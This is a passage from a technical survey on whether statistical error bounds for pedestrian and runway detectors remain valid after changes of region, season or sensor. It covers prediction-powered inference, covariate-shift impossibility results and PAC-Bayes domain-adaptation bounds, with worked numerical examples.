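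The study's closest equivalent to a test in the operating domain was a day of eighteen approaches in Florida in March 2021, flown with FAA staff present. On one runway new to the networks, two approaches went well, but in two others a parallel runway came into view first, and the system registered very high uncertainty and gave no guidance. It handled a second new runway well despite severe glare. The flights revealed specific faults, including a wrong runway width in the database that testing the network alone would not have found, but eighteen approaches are too few for a useful bound.

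### More runways, but few real landings

The most obvious remedy is to test on many more runways. *LARD 2.0* (Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues, 2025) presents an open dataset of 115,259 images covering roughly 980 runways at 260 airports. That would be enough to meet the requirement of 460 airports above if each runway counted as an independent sample. However, the images come from five simulators and mapping services, such as Microsoft Flight Simulator and Google Earth Studio, and show the runways in ideal weather, so an error bound computed from them would apply to rendered images.

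Pagetti and colleagues also took a detector trained on this dataset and tested it on a real cockpit video of one landing at Lanzarote, an airport outside the dataset. The test is a good demonstration because both the place and the camera changed, but one landing is not enough to estimate an error rate, and they do not compute a bound from it.

Bougacha (2026) notes that the first version of the dataset sampled aircraft positions in a way that produced unrealistic landings, making it hard to assess how models would perform in real operation. For a bound on average error, a test set with many impossible approaches is as unrepresentative as one with too few steep approaches.

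*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) obtains a guarantee through conformal prediction, which uses labelled images to enlarge the predicted box around a runway so that it contains the true one with a chosen frequency. Like the other evaluation bounds, this guarantee applies to any network and depends on labelled images that resemble those in operation.

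### Making a small labelled sample go further

Prediction-powered inference lets a company that can afford only a thousand northern labels also use its unlabelled images, without having to trust a critic. The method uses a second model to predict the missing labels and the real labels to correct for that model's errors. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) extend it in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*.

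Suppose the company has a large, slow network that is too big for a car but can label images overnight. As in the section on critics, some images contain no pedestrian, and false alarms count as errors. The company has n labelled northern images and N unlabelled ones. It counts the detector's true errors on the labelled images, and its disagreements with the slow network on all of them. The estimate is

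error on labelled images + ω · (disagreement on all images − disagreement on labelled images).

The term in brackets shows whether the labelled sample was unusually easy or hard. Suppose the detector gets 4.2% of 1,000 labelled images wrong. It disagrees with the slow network on 4.1% of those images but on 4.9% of all the images, so the labelled sample was probably a little too easy. With ω = 0.8, the estimate rises to 4.2% + 0.8 × (4.9% − 4.1%), or about 4.8%.

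The slow network doesn't have to be accurate. If it is wrong in the same way on labelled and unlabelled images, its mistakes cancel in the subtraction. Accuracy matters only for how much the company gains. Let ρ be the correlation between the detector's true errors and its disagreements with the slow network. With the best choice of ω, the variance of the estimate is that of the labelled sample alone multiplied by

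1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N).

With 100,000 unlabelled images and ρ = 0.8, this factor is 0.37, so the 1,000 labels give the precision of about 2,700. With ρ = 0.3, they give the precision of only about 1,100. If the slow network is useless, ρ is zero and the company has wasted only computing time.

The critic's bound, by contrast, rests on an assumption that the company can't check without labels.

Prediction-powered inference also requires independent images and a slow network trained on separate data, because the network's mistakes on the labelled images would otherwise not be typical. Its guarantee that the variance never gets worse holds only in the limit of large samples, so a confidence interval based on it is approximate, whereas Hoeffding's holds for every sample size. A thousand images with about 49 errors is probably enough for the approximation, but a sample with two or three errors has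 too few. Zou and colleagues apply the method to true and false positive rates on simulated data and a dataset of wines, so there is little evidence yet of how much it would save on camera images.

The basic version also requires the labelled and unlabelled images to come from the same distribution. Zou and colleagues add versions for covariate shift, and distinguish three quantities a developer might want: the value for the population the labelled data came from, for the population the unlabelled data came from, or for the two combined. They observe that unlabelled data can help only when the quantity depends on how common each input is, and that covariate shift then changes the quantity too. A developer therefore has to decide which population the figure should describe before computing it.

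Suppose the company labels 1,000 images in November, when 5% of them show snow, and collects unlabelled ones throughout the winter, when 20% do. To estimate the error for the whole winter, it has to give the labelled snow images more weight, which requires overlap and an unchanged p(y|x), as before. But the weight for snow is now 4 instead of the 20 it needed with images from home, and the labelled snow images at least come from the north. To find out whether the detector does as well in January snow as in November snow, the company has to label some January images.

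## Can the assumptions be established after a change of region, season or sensor?

The company could skip the January labels if it had good reason to believe that the detector errs as often in January snow as in November snow. Every method that produces a figure for the target error without target labels needs an assumption of this kind. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), for example, assumes covariate shift, overlap and bounded weights to derive the target error from source labels. Unlabelled images can show that overlap has failed or that the weights are very large, but they can't show whether covariate shift holds.

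### Two norths with the same photographs

As in the section on critics, suppose that some images contain no pedestrian, nobody has labelled the northern images, and false alarms count as errors. In many northern snow images a pale upright shape stands beside the road, and the detector reports no pedestrian. Exactly the same photographs could come from either of two possible worlds. In one, nearly all these shapes are posts caked in snow, and the detector is wrong on 12% of snow images, as it is at home. In the other, more of them are people in white coats, and the detector is wrong on 25%.

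The target error is 4.9% in the first world and 7.5% in the second. The weighted estimate is 4.9% in both, because it uses only the mix of northern images and the labels from home. The divergence and the critic's discrepancy are also the same in both worlds.

Covariate shift holds only in the first world. In the second, the same pale shape is more likely to be a person in the north than at home, so the probability of a label given the image differs between the two regions. If a coat always differed from a post in some detail of the image, the correct label for any exact set of pixels would be the same in both regions. Covariate shift would then hold in the second world too, but overlap would fail, because the home images would contain no such coats.

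A failure of overlap is easier to notice. Suppose the company finds snow in 20% of the northern images and none in its own. If the error rates for clear days, rain and night carry over, they contribute 2.5 percentage points to the target error. The home data contain no information about snow, where the detector could be always right or always wrong. The target error therefore lies between 2.5% and 22.5%, and no choice of weights can narrow that range.

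A finite sample also cannot prove that overlap is absent. If none of 10,000 independent home images shows snow, snow could still make up as much as 0.046% of the source domain, at 99% confidence. Overlap would then hold, but the weight for snow would be more than 400, so the company would be no better off than if the source domain had no snow at all.

### Which pairs of assumptions fail

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned examples of this kind into theorems. They asked which assumptions guarantee that some algorithm, given labelled source data and unlabelled target data, can find a model almost as good on the target domain as the best in its class. A small HΔH-divergence and a small λ are enough together, even without assuming covariate shift, but covariate shift and only one of the two are not.

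An example with 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line, numbered from 0 to 1,999, shows why a small divergence is not enough. The source domain consists of the odd points, all with label 0, and the target domain consists of the even points. Each model in the class has a threshold and outputs 1 below it and 0 above it. Two such models disagree only on the interval between their thresholds, and in any interval the numbers of odd and even points differ by at most one. Since each domain has 1,000 points, the HΔH-divergence is 2 × 1/1,000 = 0.002.

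Consider two worlds. Every even point has label 0 in the first and label 1 in the second. Covariate shift holds in both, because no point belongs to both domains, and in both the class contains a perfect model for the target. But the learner receives the same data in each world. Whatever model it chooses, its target errors in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong on at least half the target points. The only quantity that differs is λ, which is 0 in the first world and 0.999 in the second.

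Requiring overlap only in the formal sense would not help much. For any given sample size, the even points could have source probabilities that are positive but so small that the sample would almost certainly contain none of them.

For the other pair, let the source inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where the label is 0. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which gets only the last tenth wrong. If the target labels are 1, this model is wrong on every target input, and a model trained on reweighted source data is always right. If the target labels are 0, the results are reversed. The weighted error of the reweighted model is 0% in both cases, although its true error is 0% in one and 100% in the other. Here λ is at most 0.2, and narrower bands make it as small as one likes. (The second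 case as described breaks covariate shift, but the proof restores it by interleaving source and target points as before.)

Ben-David and colleagues add that two realistic samples will hardly ever share an input, so almost any labels are consistent with covariate shift. This makes the assumption nearly impossible to refute when it is stated for exact pixels, even with target labels. Labels can refute it if it is stated for weather categories instead, but it is then also more likely to be false.

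The theorems concern worst cases. They show that an assurance case citing covariate shift and one of the other two assumptions has not yet ruled out failure, but not that detectors usually fail when conditions change. The likelihood of failure depends on what has changed.

### A new region

The objects on the road differ between countries. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) is a set of 5,053 questions about driving scenes in six countries. Its questions for Japan are mostly about road signs, many of those for India are about pedestrians and overtaking, and those for China feature turning rules, licence plates and lane changes. *MAGneT-3D* (2026) shows that the positions of objects around the car also differ across four driving datasets. Car sizes differ too. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) found that cars in a Canadian dataset were longer and wider than those in KITTI, a German dataset,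 and that KITTI's cars were longer and wider than those in a dataset from Michigan.

The definition of a pedestrian hardly changes between countries, so the covariate shift assumption is fairly plausible for the company's detector. It is much less plausible for a component that must work out what a sign requires or which lane to take. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) trained vision-language models, which answer questions about images, only on data from countries that drive on the right. When tested on data from countries that drive on the left, the models still described scenes and judged distances relatively well, but their motion planning declined more.

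Overlap depends on the kind of object. Hodge and colleagues contrast a Chinese traffic sign, which lies outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, with a rare sign that lies inside the ODD but appears in only a few training images. The manufacturer can avoid the Chinese sign by not selling the car in China. The rare sign is harder to address in an assurance case, because the ODD allows the car to drive where it may encounter the sign despite the limited training data.

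Few measurements isolate a change of region. The closest are tests across datasets, such as those in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues, 2026). The paper scored detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Detectors trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.402 on Cityscapes, filmed mostly in German cities, and 0.298 on BDD100K, filmed in the United States. When detectors were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, the score was 0.275 in one direction and 0.025 in the other.

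Part of such a loss could come from datasets using different names for the same object. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by replacing each predicted name with the closest one in the other dataset's vocabulary, but the two scores rose by only 0.012 and 0.015. Renaming doesn't correct for differences in what annotators chose to mark, and the datasets differ in cameras as well as countries. The results show that a detector can fail badly after such a move, but they don't show how much of the failure is due to the region.

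### A new season

Winter changes the images through snow, glare and low light. It also changes the objects, since people wear thicker clothes and snow covers parked cars. The labelling rules mostly stay the same, except where they refer to something that snow can hide, such as a lane marking. The covariate shift assumption is therefore easier to defend than after a change of region, but the overlap assumption often fails because developers collect most of their images in good weather.

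Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured how detection performance changes without overlap between training and test conditions. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a dataset of driving in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Compared with clear test images from BDD100K, mAP fell by 16% to 24% in snow and by 50% to 63% at night. The detector that scored best in clear weather missed 45% of the labelled people in clear weather, 53% in snow and 64% at night.

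The average also hides large differences between types of object. In snow, the scores for cars barely changed while those for buses fell by 45% to 66%, but the snow images contain only 68 buses. Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses solely to the change of environment, but the streets, cameras and buses changed along with the weather. To separate these effects, they would have needed labelled clear-day images from the streets where ACDC was filmed.

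*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tests drone detectors on synthetic scenes that are identical except for the weather. Snow lowered mAP by 8.2 points when loosely placed boxes counted as correct and by 12.2 points when boxes had to be accurate. The detectors missed more drones but raised hardly any more false alarms. Snow alone therefore harms detection, at least in rendered images.

Snow can also appear to improve detection. Yang and Bos tested five detectors that use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, on 4,100 labelled frames of winter driving in Michigan. The detectors had trained only in clear weather, yet they scored higher in heavier snowfall. Removing the snowflakes from the data raised the scores further, but the trend remained. Yang and Bos attribute the trend to the number of laser points that land on each car, which was higher in the snowier frames, perhaps because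 settled snow makes cars larger and less shiny. When they modelled which cars the detectors found, point count and distance accounted for 40% to 50% of the importance and snowfall for less than 3%.

Weighting by weather assumes that the error rate in snow is the same in both regions. But that rate may depend mainly on how far away the pedestrians are and how clearly they stand out, and both can differ between two places with equal snowfall. The error rate could therefore rise from 12% to 25% without an unusual cause, such as pedestrians wearing white coats.

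When a condition is missing from the data, developers can generate it. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025, *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*) had no real runway images taken at night, so they added images from a commercial flight simulator. This creates nominal overlap, but developers then have to assume that a detector responds the same way to simulated and real darkness. Pagetti and colleagues found that a runway detector trained only on images from one simulator, X-Plane, did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from four other simulators and mapping services.

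### A new sensor

A change of sensor alters every image even when the scene stays the same. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a change in a driving simulator. They replayed identical scenes, with the same traffic and weather, through 14 arrangements of cameras on cars and trucks, and trained four detectors that combine images from several cameras. Three of the four failed almost completely when the field of view differed from the one in training. The detectors were already weak, with an average mAP of at most 0.16 on the arrangements they were trained on, but only the change of cameras can explain the failure.

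Weighting by weather or type of object would be useless here because the mix of scenes is the same for every arrangement. Every weight would be 1, and the estimated target error would equal the source error. Weighting by pixels would fail for lack of overlap, as it did with the camera that left a noise pattern.

Bader and colleagues also define a distance between two camera arrangements, computed from the number of cameras and their positions, directions and fields of view. The distance ranked unfamiliar arrangements by difficulty fairly well for three detectors, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 (1 is a perfect ranking), but the correlation for the fourth was 0.10. Bader and colleagues describe predicting the actual loss as challenging and somewhat unstable. Like a divergence, the distance can help a company decide which new car to test first, but it doesn't provide an error rate.

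Lidar has the same problem because each sensor model scans the scene in its own pattern. *GBlobs* (2025) attributes detectors' poor performance on datasets they weren't trained on to these patterns. Yang and Bos avoided this problem, but their method required labels from the target domain. They retrained their detectors on half of the Canadian dataset, whose lidar has 32 channels instead of 64, and then tested them on the other half.

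Labels also depend on the sensor. Bader and colleagues label only objects that the cameras can see, so the same scenes contain 179,926 labelled objects with ten cameras and 159,907 with six. Pagetti and colleagues count a runway as a target only if the aircraft is inside a defined approach cone. When they also counted runways for which the aircraft was just outside the cone, the same detector's mAP on the same images fell from 0.967 to 0.908. The position of the same runway also differs by a few metres between their image sources, so an aircraft near the edge of the cone can be inside it in one source and outside it in another, which changes the correct label.

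### Allowing for a limited violation

A company that can't establish the covariate shift assumption can ask how large a violation of it would invalidate its safety claim. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which concerns language models that stand in for consumers in surveys, proposes a sensitivity analysis of this kind. The analysis sets a limit Γ on how much the average answer for any input may differ between the domains, and computes the worst result for each value of Γ.

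Let Γ be the largest amount by which the detector's error rate may rise under any weather condition. Ignoring sampling margins, the ceiling is then 4.9% + Γ. To cover a rise from 12% to 25% in snow, Γ must be 13 percentage points, which gives a ceiling of 17.9%. If the company assumes that the error rate rises only in snow, the ceiling is 7.5%.

The calculation is more useful in reverse. If the safety requirement is 6%, the claim holds as long as the error rate in northern snow is at most 17.5%. A reviewer who knows northern winters can discuss that limit, but the analysis can't establish whether the actual rate is within it. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* suggests choosing the largest plausible Γ from the amount of covariate shift, citing evidence that changes in the labels are typically no larger than changes in the inputs. The two norths, which have the same images and differ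 only in their labels, show why "typically" is too weak for a guarantee.

Chen and Xia estimate the size of the change in labels directly. On synthetic data in which every target label was higher by 1.0 on average, their estimate stayed close to 1.0 until the labels became very noisy, when it was too high. An overestimate errs on the safe side, but the estimator needs target labels, and it measures the average change, whereas Γ limits the largest.

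Another approach is to find the worst error over every distribution within a stated distance of the source. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, mention a method of this type for prediction sets. For an error rate, the calculation is short. Give each combination of image and label a weight, as before, and let ρ be the variance of these weights. The rise in error is the covariance between the weights and the errors, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. So

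ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + √( ρ · ε_S(h) · (1 − ε_S(h)) ).

The change in the mix of weather alone gives ρ = 4.15 and a ceiling of 30% on the error. In the second world, where detection in snow also becomes harder, ρ must be at least 4.79, and the ceiling is 32%. The bound covers changes in the labels and needs no list of weather conditions, but it is far above the true error of 7.5% because it allows the extra weight to fall on the detector's mistakes wherever they are. The company could estimate only the 4.15 from unlabelled images.

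### Tests that may refuse

Some learning methods inspect the target data before giving a guarantee. In testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, then either accepts and outputs a model or rejects. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) describes the standard guarantee. If the algorithm accepts, the model's target error is at most λ plus the lowest source error in the class plus a small tolerance ε, except with small probability. If the two domains have the same distribution of inputs, the algorithm must accept.

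One such algorithm multiplies the model's output by various products of the inputs, averages the results in each domain, and rejects if any average differs too much between domains. A rejection at least protects the developer from a false assurance. However, the algorithm is allowed to reject whenever the domains differ, and the company already knows that the home region differs from the north.

Even if the test accepts, the model's target error can be high, because the guarantee still includes λ. In the example of the odd and even points, a test based on thresholds would find almost no difference and accept, but the model could be wrong on every target input. The known efficient algorithms also cover only simple classes, such as linear classifiers, and require the source inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve. Under the stronger guarantee that Stavropoulos proposes,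 even linear classifiers require a lot of computation. For a broad family of algorithms, the proven minimum running time roughly squares each time the developer halves ε.

That stronger guarantee uses a new measure, the shift multiaccuracy error:

SMAE(h) = max over f in H of ( ε_T(h, f) − ε_S(f) ).

It is small if h disagrees with each model f on the target domain hardly more often than f is wrong on the source domain. Developers can estimate it without target labels. Let f* be the model with the smallest joint error. By definition, the disagreement between h and f* on the target domain is at most the source error of f* plus SMAE(h). The triangle inequality used for the divergence bound then gives

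ε_T(h) ≤ SMAE(h) + λ.

Suppose H contains the company's detector and every model that reverses the detector's answers under one or more of the four weather conditions. The maximum comes from the model that reverses them in rain, at night and in snow. It disagrees with the detector on 70% of northern images and is wrong on 29.4% of home images, so the SMAE is 40.6%. This bound is 40.6% plus λ, compared with 42% plus λ for the earlier one. The improvement is small because it cannot exceed twice the detector's source error.

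The 40.6% figure is the same in both northern cases, while λ for this class is 6.9% in the first and 9.5% in the second. The new measure gives developers a better training objective and makes the bound somewhat tighter, but the part of the bound that depends on northern labels is still unknown.

### A hundred labels from the north

Labelling 100 independent snow images from the north would distinguish the two worlds fairly well, since the company should find about 12 errors in one and 25 in the other. If it finds 12, the exact binomial bound with δ = 0.01 puts the error rate in northern snow at no more than 21.6%. Together with the 2.5 points from the other conditions, this gives an overall ceiling of 6.8%, assuming the error rates in those conditions carry over and ignoring their margins. Without the labels, a company with no snow at home would have a ceiling of 22.5%.

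If the company wants the same assurance for several groups at once, it needs more labels. Han and colleagues calculated how many labels are needed for prediction sets that must contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, for each class separately. Each class has a threshold for inclusion in the set. They first use a version of the two-worlds argument to prove that, if nothing links the labels of the two domains, a rule that uses no target labels and works in both worlds must return unnecessarily large sets in one of them.

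They then show that an audit with labelled target data can find the thresholds, and how its size must grow. For K classes and a tolerance ε on each threshold, the total number of labels grows in proportion to

K · ln(K) / ε².

The factor K appears because each class needs its own labels, and ln(K) appears because all the thresholds must be right at the same time. Han and colleagues prove that no audit with fixed numbers of labels per class can improve on this rate in the worst case.

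There is also a minimum below which the audit says nothing useful about a class. With a target of 90% and an overall confidence of 1 − δ, each class needs at least

ln(2K/δ) / ln(1/0.9)

labels. For 60 classes and δ = 0.05 this is 74 per class, or 4,440 in all. With fewer, the only safe choice is to include that class in every set. Just above the minimum the sets are still large. In a test on recognising 60 human actions, sets based on 79 labels per class were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary thresholds, which lack the joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class they were 2.25 times as large.

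These numbers matter to the company if it wants separate guarantees for children, cyclists and wheelchair users, and the rare groups then require the most data. They don't apply to a single error rate, which needs no separate threshold for each class. Han and colleagues simulated an audit of 345 classes with 31,395 labels, enough for the required 91 per class if the classes were equally common. When the most common classes were ten times as common as the rarest, an average of 59% of the classes had no usable threshold. In the north, the company would have to record about 500 independent images to get 100 with snow, but about 100,000 to get 100 examples of something that appears in one image in a thousand.

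## How large are the bounds when computed for neural networks?

Even if the company's disputed assumptions are all true, so that covariate shift holds, the regions overlap, and it knows each importance weight exactly, the bound can still be useless if it has to allow for how closely training fitted the network to its data. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) proposed that engineers use generalization bounds for networks when calculating a whole system's hazard rate, much as they already use hardware failure rates. They conceded that even a promising recent bound for deep networks was still orders of magnitude above the measured error, and that comparison did not involve any shift.

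The upper bounds of 7% to 10% from reweighting did not have this problem, because the company had finalized its detector before drawing the 10,000 test images. Complexity bounds are for developers who want to compute a guarantee from their training images.

### Paying for every model in the class

Training could have picked any model in the class, so a complexity bound has to hold for all of them at once. In a classic version, the true source error exceeds the measured one by at most

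√( 4 (d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ)) / m ),

where d is the VC dimension, m is the number of labelled images and e is 2.718. With a VC dimension of one million and ten million images, this allows a gap of 126 percentage points before any term for shift. Stripped of its constants, to √(d ln(2m/d)/m), the formula still gives 55 points. Getting the full version down to ten points would take about four billion images.

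A VC dimension of one million is also modest. For common types of network, the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to p · l · ln(p/l), where p is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and l is the number of layers. A small network that passes 1,024 pixels through two layers of 600 units to two outputs has 976,802 parameters. Ignoring the constant of proportionality, the formula gives about 37 million for this network.

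### Paying for the distance that training covers

A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the size of the class with a measure of how far training moved. Before seeing the data that will evaluate the bound, the developer chooses a prior π, a probability distribution over the network's parameters. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior ρ, usually a bell curve centred on the trained parameters. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error of networks drawn at random from ρ satisfies

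true error ≤ (1/γ) · measured error + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2γ(1 − γ)m ).

The developer fixes γ, a number between 0 and 1, in advance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(ρ‖π), is zero when ρ and π are the same. If both are bell curves with standard deviation s in every direction, the divergence equals the squared distance between their centres divided by 2s². A larger s makes the divergence smaller but disturbs the network's parameters more, which tends to raise the measured error.

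A prior centred on the random initial values is usually too far from the trained parameters to give a useful bound. If training moves each of the 976,802 parameters by 0.01 and s is 0.03, the divergence is about 54,000. With 70,000 images, this adds at least 155 percentage points to the bound.

Developers can shorten the distance between the prior and the posterior by using part of the data to choose the prior. They train the network briefly on, say, 30% of the images and centre the prior on the resulting parameters. They then continue training on all the images to get the posterior, and evaluate the bound on the 70% that did not influence the prior. If this further training moves each parameter by only 0.001, the divergence falls to 543 and adds 2.2 points to the bound.

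Under covariate shift, the weighted version of the bound replaces the measured error with weighted source error and multiplies the whole second term by the largest importance weight, so each unit of divergence raises the bound more. For the company's detector, the largest weight is 20. The table shows the ceilings for 10,000 home images with δ = 0.01, assuming that the measured errors equal their expected values and that γ suits each case.

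| Divergence of posterior from prior | Ceiling at home (true error 1.97%) | Ceiling in the north (true error 4.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 14% |
| 100 | 5.3% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 412% |

The data used to evaluate the bound in the top row did not influence the network, so the company is testing on held-out images. The resulting bound of 9.0% is close to the 9.4% that Bernstein's inequality gave with the same largest weight. A bound becomes more like an ordinary held-out test as data-informed priors bring it closer to the true error.

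### Twenty-five bounds that nobody had computed

Breitholtz and Johansson (2022), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, checked whether published shift bounds could serve as guarantees. They listed 25 papers from 2007 to 2021 and asked whether each bound contains terms that developers cannot estimate, whether it is tractable for neural networks, and whether the paper calculated it. In 22 of the 25, some term requires target labels or an untestable assumption, and this is often λ or a related term. Nine bounds are tractable. None of the papers calculated its whole bound, but some calculated parts, generally for simpler models.

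Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four bounds themselves. One is the weighted bound in the table above, which they built by combining importance weights with PAC-Bayes. They also built a kernel bound, which adds a distance between the domains to the source error and the PAC-Bayes term. This distance is the largest difference between a function's average values in the two domains, taken over a chosen family of smooth functions. The kernel bound needs no importance weights, but it assumes that a function in that family describes how the network's error varies with the pixels, which nobody can test without overlap.

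The other two bounds come from earlier work by Pascal Germain and colleagues and rest on an identity. If two networks drawn from the posterior each choose between two labels, their average error is half the rate at which they disagree plus the rate at which both are wrong. The multiplicative bound uses the disagreement rate on unlabelled target images and the rate of shared errors on source images, multiplied by the largest weight. If the largest weight is 11, shared errors on 4% of source images add at least 44 percentage points to the bound, even if such images hardly ever occur in the target domain.

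The additive bound is the source error plus half the change in disagreement and the whole change in shared errors. Developers need target labels to calculate the change in shared errors, and Breitholtz and Johansson supplied them for comparison. But anyone who knows the rate of shared errors in the target domain can add half the disagreement there to get the target error itself, without a bound.

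### Mixed digits and chest X-rays

They designed both tasks so that covariate shift and overlap would hold. For the first, they mixed MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, with MNIST-M, in which the digits are blended with patches of photographs. In the source domain, one twelfth of the zeros came from MNIST-M, and this share rose by a twelfth with each digit, to ten twelfths for the nines. The remaining images formed the target domain, so a zero on a photographic background was eleven times as common there as in the source. The network had to decide whether a digit was below five.

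The second task used two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. The source domain combined CheXpert with a fifth of ChestX-ray14, totalling 246,072 images. The target domain was the rest of ChestX-ray14. The network had to recognise X-rays labelled as showing no finding. The largest weight was again about 11.

On each task they trained LeNet-5 (a small image network), the network with 976,802 parameters described above, and the deeper ResNet50. All four bounds exceeded 100% on both tasks without data-informed priors, but some became informative with them. The additive bound was the tightest overall, but it used target labels. The weighted bound was nearly as tight, and was the tightest that a developer could have estimated. Breitholtz (2023), in *Towards practical and provable domain adaptation*, adds that the other two were hard to keep tight even on the digits.

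The multiplicative bound was large because its factor of 11 applies to every shared error as well as to the divergence. Early in training, most of the kernel bound came from the distance between the two sets of pixels, which training cannot reduce.

A finer search over γ could have made the weighted bound somewhat tighter, and Breitholtz and Johansson mention this as a possible improvement. They tried seven values, and the two highest were 0.5 and 0.99. With a weighted error of 5% on the digits (an invented figure) and a negligible divergence, either value gives a bound of about 10%, while γ = 0.9 would give about 6%.

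A longer search for γ would not remove the conflict between low target error and a low bound. As training went on, the parameters moved away from the prior and the bounds rose. The bound and the target error generally did not reach their lowest values at the same point, so a developer who stopped training at the lowest bound would lose some accuracy. Architectures that performed better tended to have lower bounds, which fits the view that theory can guide design, but Breitholtz and Johansson consider this evidence inconclusive. When they gave ResNet50 larger X-ray images, its error seemed to fall, but its lowest bound did not consistently fall too.

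### How favourable the test was

Breitholtz and Johansson treated the importance weights as known exactly. They had mixed the domains themselves, so they could calculate each weight from the number of images with each label in each collection. A company with only unlabelled northern images would have to estimate the weights, and any error would weaken the guarantee. They point out that common benchmarks, such as moving from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, blatantly violate overlap.

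The X-ray task is even more favourable. Its target domain contains no CheXpert images, so these have a weight of zero, while each ChestX-ray14 image has a weight of about 11. The weighted error is therefore the error on the roughly 22,000 ChestX-ray14 images in the source, which are labelled images from the target domain. A developer could hold out half of them and test the finished network on those. Hoeffding's margin would be 1.4 points at δ = 0.01, without importance weights or a prior.

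That test would also apply to the network in use, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound of this kind limits the average error of networks with randomly perturbed parameters. The unperturbed network could have a higher error than that average.

Developers can only estimate an average over random networks. Leaving the trained network as it is, as in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), would also remove this practical difficulty. Breitholtz and Johansson estimated the average from five pairs of networks and describe no allowance for estimation error. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues, 2022) uses Hoeffding's inequality for such averages, which gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)) for k networks. With ten networks and δ = 0.01, the margin is 51 percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take about 26,000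 networks. Breitholtz and Johansson's ten networks probably had similar error rates, so their estimate may well be good, but the stated confidence does not account for the error in it.

Finally, both tasks had only two labels, and most of the images were 32 × 32 pixels. A pedestrian detector has to find an unknown number of people in a much larger image.

### Larger networks and later work

Sicilia and colleagues extended PAC-Bayes shift bounds to more than two labels and studied over 12,000 models on five collections of images and text. For most of the collections, they trained small models on features from a large pretrained network. The smallest joint error on the samples was very often close to zero. This offers limited reassurance, because a network flexible enough to memorise both samples can fit them without error whatever the labels are.

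The same study also tested whether larger divergences went with larger changes in error. The rank correlation was 0.54 for the HΔH-divergence and 0.58 for a version that fixes one of the two models. On digits, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.23. These results only weakly support using divergences to guide design, at least for images.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, computed non-vacuous bounds for a much larger network, EfficientNet-B7, which sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. They fix the network first and use only its errors on test images, so the number of parameters does not matter. Their measure of shift is the Hellinger distance H, which runs from 0 for identical domains to 1 for domains with nothing in common. If ε is the source error and q = H²(2 − H²), then, ignoring sampling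 margins, the target error is at most

ε + 2(1 − H²) √( q ε(1 − ε) ) + q(1 − 2ε),

as long as H² is no more than 1 − √ε.

For the company's two mixes of weather, H² is 0.126 and the ceiling is 36%. That ceiling is lower than the divergence bound of 42% plus λ, and it holds even if the labelling rule changes, provided H includes that change. But it is more than seven times the true error. If the safety requirement were 6%, H could be at most 0.075. The company would reach that limit if snow rose from 1% to about 4% of images and the other conditions kept their relative shares. The true error would then be only 2.3%.

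The bound is loose here because it covers the most harmful shift at a given distance, and a change in the weather is much milder. Weber and colleagues found the bound quite tight on a task closer to the worst case. In that task, a network had learned to recognise digits by their colour, and the colours were then swapped in a growing share of the images.

In that task they knew the distance because they had created the shift. For ImageNet they plot the bound against a range of assumed distances, and they describe estimating the distance from real data as largely an open problem. The bound is non-vacuous for small enough shifts, but a company cannot tell whether its shift is small enough. For the camera with the constant noise pattern, H is 1 and the formula gives no bound.

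A brief search for work from 2024 to 2026 found no full shift bound computed for an object detector or a segmentation network, which labels every pixel. The critic's ceilings and the estimates by Chen and Xia are for simpler tasks, mainly image classification. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (2024) compares the values of several shift bounds, including one by Germain and colleagues, but uses logistic regression on synthetic data. In 2024, Wang and Mao proposed a new divergence bound and highlighted the performance of the training method based on it. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) treats bounds as vacuous if they hold for every possible setting of a network's parameters, and instead evaluates the trained network on a separate sample.

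## Does a bound on average error cover the failures that matter for safety?

Suppose the company had a valid, tight bound showing that its detector misses a pedestrian in at most 5% of northern images. A safety engineer would still have to find out how often a car fails to brake for someone. That might happen less than once in two million approaches if the misses are scattered at random over the frames of each approach, but it could happen once in twenty if they are concentrated in the same approaches.

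### What counts as an error

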